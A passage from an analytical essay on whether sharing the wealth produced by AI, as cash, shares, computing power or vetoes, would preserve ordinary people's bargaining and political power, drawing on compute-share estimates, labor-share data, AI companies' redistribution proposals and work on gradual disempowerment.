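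Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, compared with 386,000 a year earlier. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5 times, but its share of the world's stock grew only about 1.5 times because that stock tripled.

Calculating a share also requires an estimate of everyone else's computing power. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but installing them takes time, and Epoch AI thinks between 12 and 16 million may have been running. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 9 percent of the chips sold, but 11 percent of those running if there were 16 million, or 15 percent if there were 12 million. Its absolute figure is uncertain too, with a range of about 1.25 to 2.19 million. The unit is also imperfect, because it compares chips by their peak speed, and a chip's usefulness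 depends on the task.

A share can grow quickly only for a limited time. In one of Epoch's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. Soon afterward their share would stop rising because they could not grow faster than the world as a whole, but their computing power could still triple every year, increasing what they could do with it.

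Whether the share or the amount of computing power matters depends on the use. A hospital that needs eight chips to run a model needs eight no matter how many Google has. Its share matters when it has to buy or rent them, because factories can make only so many chips in a year. At least until chipmakers build more factories, the chips that one buyer gets are unavailable to others. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to get more computing power.

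Influence over an outcome, Felsenthal and Machover's other kind of power, need not match anyone's share. Suppose a pause in AI training works only if the owners of at least 95 percent of the world's computing power join it. Google could block the pause by staying out, and so could the Chinese companies if they acted together, even though they own about a fifth as much computing power as Google. If the pause needed only 90 percent, Google could still block it, but the Chinese companies would need help.

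### A smaller share of a larger income

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In that quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

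Employees can receive a smaller share of total income and still be paid more. Suppose total income grows by 4.3 percent in a year, after inflation, while employees' share falls from 50 to 49.6 percent. Their total pay rises by about 3.5 percent. It would fall only if their share dropped below about 47.9 percent.

Company owners receive only part of the income that does not go to employees. The rest includes the earnings of the self-employed, rent, interest, some taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which may be rising because AI chips go out of date quickly. Suppose total income is 100 and employees get 50. Companies then buy chips that add 1 to annual output but cost 1 a year to replace. Total income rises to 101 and employees' share falls to 49.5 percent, though employees and owners have the same amount to spend as before.

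Employees' share also doesn't measure how pay is distributed among them. If AI companies pay a few researchers millions while most other people's wages fall, the share could stay the same. Some employees also own company stock through their pensions, so returns on their savings may replace part of the pay they lose.

Even if owners have gained at employees' expense, labor's share of income doesn't measure power. The share may have fallen because employers can now replace anyone who asks for a raise, which would mean employees have lost power. But it would also fall if industries that need little labor grew faster than the rest, even if every worker could bargain as well as before.

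Power can also fall before income does. When the upstream families in the valley bought a dredging machine, the downstream families could no longer threaten a strike, although everyone still harvested as much grain as before. If AI gives employers something like that machine, employees may lose bargaining power even while their share of income is steady or rising.

To detect such a loss, researchers would need to look at what happens when the two sides disagree. They could compare how often strikes of similar size win raises, or how much pay people lose when they leave one employer for another. For political influence, they could look at how often legislators pass measures that most employees support and large employers oppose. If employees lost more of these conflicts while their incomes kept rising, that would be much better evidence that prosperity had not protected their power than a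 fall in their share from 50 percent to 49.6 percent.

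## The argument applied to wealth produced by AI

If employees do lose bargaining power to AI, the companies that build it have ideas for replacing their income. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Gardels explains in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory".

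Altman has changed his mind about what to share. In 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model to use, resell or donate (Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). In 2026 he said he no longer believed in a universal basic income as much as he once had. Weeks writes in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that he now prefers "collective ownership" of computing power, company shares or something else.

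OpenAI has also discussed donating between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to the federal government to start a fund, though The Free Press Journal reports that the two sides have not agreed on final terms. According to Moon (2026), Altman wants the other leading AI companies to give 5 percent too.

Anthropic's proposals depend on how many people lose their jobs. At an unemployment rate of about 5 percent, the government would open an investment account for every child at birth and insure workers against falling wages. At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance. If unemployment rose beyond historic highs, it would consider a basic income or an AI wealth fund (The Decoder). Unemployment was 4.3 percent when Anthropic published the plan (Fortune, 2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also supports progressive taxation and says that all of the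 company's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and give the public half of the major AI companies, a stake worth $7 trillion. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that these companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for national wealth funds. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69 percent of survey respondents supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund.

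Divided among about 340 million Americans, $7 trillion is roughly $20,600 each. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get about $820 a year. At the same valuations, a 5 percent stake would pay each person about $82 a year.

The founders' pledge is a commitment, but most of the other ideas are still proposals.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. A government also needs productive taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate its citizens, and it needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. If AI could do all this work, the government could manage without most citizens' cooperation.

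This can happen without anyone planning it. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on having people check all of them will lose business to rivals that don't. States face similar pressure from other states. And if people expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, which makes replacing human workers even more attractive.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build on a similar comparison to argue that once people in power get their revenue from AI, they will stop investing in ordinary citizens, because schools and wages will no longer bring them a return. Drago and Laine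 expect companies to freeze entry-level hiring first, then lay off workers in waves that move up the ranks.

Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its people still control the government that manages the oil money. But Norway also continued to need its citizens' work and taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, a government would have less need for either.

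*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how people could also lose the usual way of catching up. Today a nurse can save part of her wages and buy shares or start a business. If labor's share of income shrinks greatly without redistribution, most income will go to owners of capital and land. Others would then find it increasingly hard to "claw back relative influence through hard work".

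A lead can also widen when everyone is on the same growth path. Suppose growth keeps speeding up, so that the size of an economy after *t* periods is exp(*t*²). A group one period ahead has an economy of exp((*t* + 1)²), which is about 20 times as large as the other group's after one period and about 150 times after two. If the growth rate were constant, the ratio would stay the same.

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration narrowly. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A trillion-dollar fortune does not meet this definition if voters can still tax it away.

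What Stead and Hobbs call "human redundancy" could entrench such power. People have kept a stake in institutions that needed their labor, spending, military service and cooperation, and automation could reduce all four needs. Loyal AI systems could also free leaders from depending on the generals, officials or directors who might otherwise remove them.

Amodei, who runs one of the companies concerned, shares some of this worry. He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that the social contract may stop working if that need disappears. He adds that wealth is already more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today, while Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion.

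Payments could make recipients more dependent on whoever pays them. Weeks fears that private schemes will replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and calls for public legislation and progressive taxes instead. But Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger in public payments, because people would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People might interrupt that progress while they still have the power to. In November 2026, for example, voters in ten American states sided against the industry on nearly every local data center measure.

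### What recipients could do with the money

Those who propose sharing AI's gains think that doing so could protect people's influence as well as their incomes. Gardels quotes OpenAI's paper, which calls for AI to give people everywhere "real influence" in their jobs, in the economy and in politics. Amodei thinks taxes and philanthropy could reduce both job losses and the concentration of economic power.

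A household with savings can hire a lawyer, pay for a course, or move away from a place that one company dominates. It can also pool its money with others. If a million households each gave $100 a year to a campaign, they would raise $100 million a year, more than all the AI groups together spent on the 2026 midterms. Organizing a million households is difficult, but AI could make some of the work cheaper, such as finding people with the same complaint and drafting their letters.

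Recipients may not need the most powerful AI for this. OpenAI holds that some systems may need tight controls for safety, and that most people need AI that is useful, affordable and private. That is reasonable for a tenant whose lease clearly forbids her eviction, since a competent argument should be enough. It is less reassuring if she is bargaining against a company whose model can predict what she will accept.

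Controllers may also have little reason to take what recipients have. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could create enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Suppose this costs 1 percent of total output and the controllers keep the other 99 percent. Taking everything would increase their holdings by only about 1 percent. If each extra unit of wealth is worth less to them than the one before, that last percent is worth very little. The pledge by Anthropic's founders suggests some controllers are willing to give up far more.

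But a controller who wants to stay ahead of a rival may value the last percent highly, because it could decide which of them wins. Controllers may also want to take away recipients' influence while leaving their wealth alone. Someone with $1 trillion may care a great deal about whether other people can vote to tax him, even if he doesn't care about their houses. Amodei's practical argument for taxation has force only while people have that power. He warns billionaires that if they do not support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

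### Cash, shares, computing power and votes

Amodei writes that those leading AI's economic boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". How much power a gift transfers depends largely on whether the giver can take it back, whether it helps recipients resist the giver, and whether it grows as those who control AI become more capable.

| What people receive | Can the giver take it back? | Does it help them resist? | Does it grow with the controllers' capacity? |
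|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Can stop future payments, but not take savings | Yes, it can pay for lawyers, campaigns or a move | Only if a rule ties it to AI profits |
| Tradable shares | Not easily, if people own them outright | Yes, people can sell them, and some shares carry votes | Yes, while people keep them |
| Computing power | Yes, if the company runs the machines | Yes, if people can run good models on it | A fixed percentage does, but a fixed amount does not |
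| Votes or vetoes over the systems | Only by changing or ignoring the rules | Yes, if someone enforces them | Yes, if they cover whatever the systems can do |

A law can make cash payments harder to stop. But a payment that depends on the unemployment rate could end when the rate falls, even if new jobs pay badly.

People's wealth keeps up with the company's only if they keep their shares. Poor households may have to sell first, for example to pay a hospital bill, and rich investors could buy most of the shares. According to Gardels, the top 10 percent of Americans already own 93 percent of equities. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a household from using its shares to pay a lawyer. The company could also issue new shares to other investors, which would reduce the percentage of the company that recipients own.

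Citizens may receive a public fund's returns without controlling its shares. If a company paid Altman's 2.5 percent levy every year in new shares and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years and more than half after 28. If those shares carried votes, whoever appointed the fund's managers would then control the company. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Those benefits are more likely if citizens can influence the managers than if the managers answer only to a president.

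People facing a stronger opponent can use computing power to check a contract, look for security flaws or prepare a lawsuit. But a company that supplies it could refuse to run a search for evidence against itself. A town that owned its chips and ran an open-weight model on them would be harder to cut off, although its chips would go out of date. A share of one model's computing power also doesn't give people access to a better model that the company keeps for itself.

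People do not need to be rich to hold a veto. If a company needs residents' consent before it uses AI to set their rents, they can refuse no matter how capable the system becomes. But a veto cannot make a company provide a service, and people who live on the company's payments may feel obliged to consent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The government, rather than the people affected, would hold this kind of veto, and it would not cover a deployment that was safe but gave the company more control over its customers.

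### A town's reservoir

Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $1 billion a year and gives 1 percent of it to a town of 10,000 households, or $1,000 each. Over twenty years the annual profit grows to $100 billion. If the town receives cash and the payments grow tenfold, each household gets $10,000 a year. If the town instead owns 1 percent of the company, and the company pays out all its profit, each household gets $100,000 a year.

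The company then wants the town's reservoir to cool a data center. Suppose both sides spend a full year's income on the dispute, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined spending.

| Situation | What each household can spend | Town's chance of keeping the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | 1% |
| Later, with cash | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Later, if the company has stopped the cash and each household has saved $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.02% |
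| Later, with shares | $100,000 | 1% |

Shares do much better than cash, but they only restore the town's original chance of winning, even though its households are now a hundred times richer. To have an even chance, the town would have to own half the company. A veto over the use of the reservoir would protect the town completely, even without payments, as long as a court enforced the veto and the company obeyed the court.

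The town might not have to win. Suppose it could replace the reservoir with wells that cost $50 million, or $5,000 per household. It could not have afforded them from one year's payments at the start, but it can now, even if it receives only cash. Losing the reservoir would then be expensive but not disastrous. But if data centers had bid up the cost of wells a hundredfold, to $500,000 per household, even a year's income from the shares would not be enough.

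The company may also have depended on the town. Suppose that many residents worked for it at the start, and a strike would have cost it $200 million. The company would then have had good reason to leave the reservoir alone, even though it could have outspent the town by 99 to 1. If AI later does those jobs, the residents lose that protection whether they receive cash or shares.

### Which steps the evidence supports

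That loss of protection does not depend on the claim that power is comparative, the first step of the numbered argument. The town's workers lose their power to strike once the company no longer needs them, even if its profits have not grown. If its profits grow a hundredfold and it still needs them, a strike might cost it more than before. Their power is relational because it depends on whether the company needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* therefore offer a different reason to doubt that sharing wealth will preserve people's power.

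Kulveit and colleagues do rely on comparison when they describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich but lose relative influence over the economy. They expect markets to shift toward AI systems' activities as the systems gain more of the world's resources. But a baker needs only enough customers to cover his costs, however much other people spend on data centers. Relative spending matters more when buyers compete for something scarce, such as land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues think such competition could eventually make even necessities unaffordable, which they call "absolute disempowerment".

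The second step says that people's security and influence depend on their power. These works support this claim better for influence than for security. In Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, people may live as well as they do now and suffer less crime, but have less say in how the government treats them. Stead and Hobbs treat gaining power and using it to disempower others as separate conditions, so they do not assume that people are unsafe whenever someone else is much stronger. The more severe scenarios depend on how rulers or AI systems use their new freedom, since having fewer reasons to protect people does not in itself give them a reason to do harm.

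The third step, that sharing raises only what people hold in absolute terms, is true of a fixed cash payment but not of shares that keep pace with the controllers' wealth or of vetoes over what the controllers may do. The step may even understate the problem if payments make people dependent on whoever sends them, because recipients could then gain money while losing power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse most directly support the fourth step, that controllers' capacities grow faster than recipients' holdings. Their argument applies if labor's share of income falls sharply and governments do not redistribute enough. Large enough taxes could prevent the gap from growing, but the taxpayers who would lose the most from them would also have the most money to spend on opposing them. The rapid growth of AI companies' computing power is consistent with this step, though it does not show how much of it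 anyone could use against households.

### When controllers compete

The argument treats controllers as a single group, but they may be rivals. If twenty companies offer similar AI services, a household that loses its account with one can switch to another. Companies may also support opposing candidates, as they did in 2026, and candidates on both sides then need votes.

Competition can also make recipients of shared wealth valuable as customers. *The Intelligence Curse* observes that markets now reward investment in people because people both produce and consume. Shared wealth could keep them as consumers after they lose their jobs, but only companies competing with one another would have much reason to value their custom.

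Suppose a single company pays $100 in tax, the government gives the money to a household, and the household spends it on the company's services, which cost $40 to provide. The company gets its $100 back but is $40 worse off than if it had paid no tax and provided nothing. If ten companies each pay $10, the one that wins the household's business makes $50 after its tax and costs, while each of the others loses $10. Every company therefore wants to please the household. But together they still lose $40, so as a group they would gain if the tax were repealed.

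Competition does not protect workers in the same way. If none of the twenty companies needs employees, a worker gains nothing by threatening to leave one for another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is one of the main reasons companies replace people. A company that kept paying workers it did not need would have less to spend on computing power than its rivals.

The same pressure could discourage a company from sharing its profits unless its rivals did too. Requiring every leading AI company to contribute, as Altman suggests, would reduce that problem. Donating existing shares would also do less damage than paying cash, because the cost would fall on shareholders instead of the budget for chips.

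A national law can impose the same tax on every domestic company, but it doesn't apply to companies abroad. If a rival country let its companies keep and reinvest more of their profits, the first country's government might cut its tax to keep up. Its citizens would have to weigh a larger share of the wealth against the danger of falling behind a foreign power.
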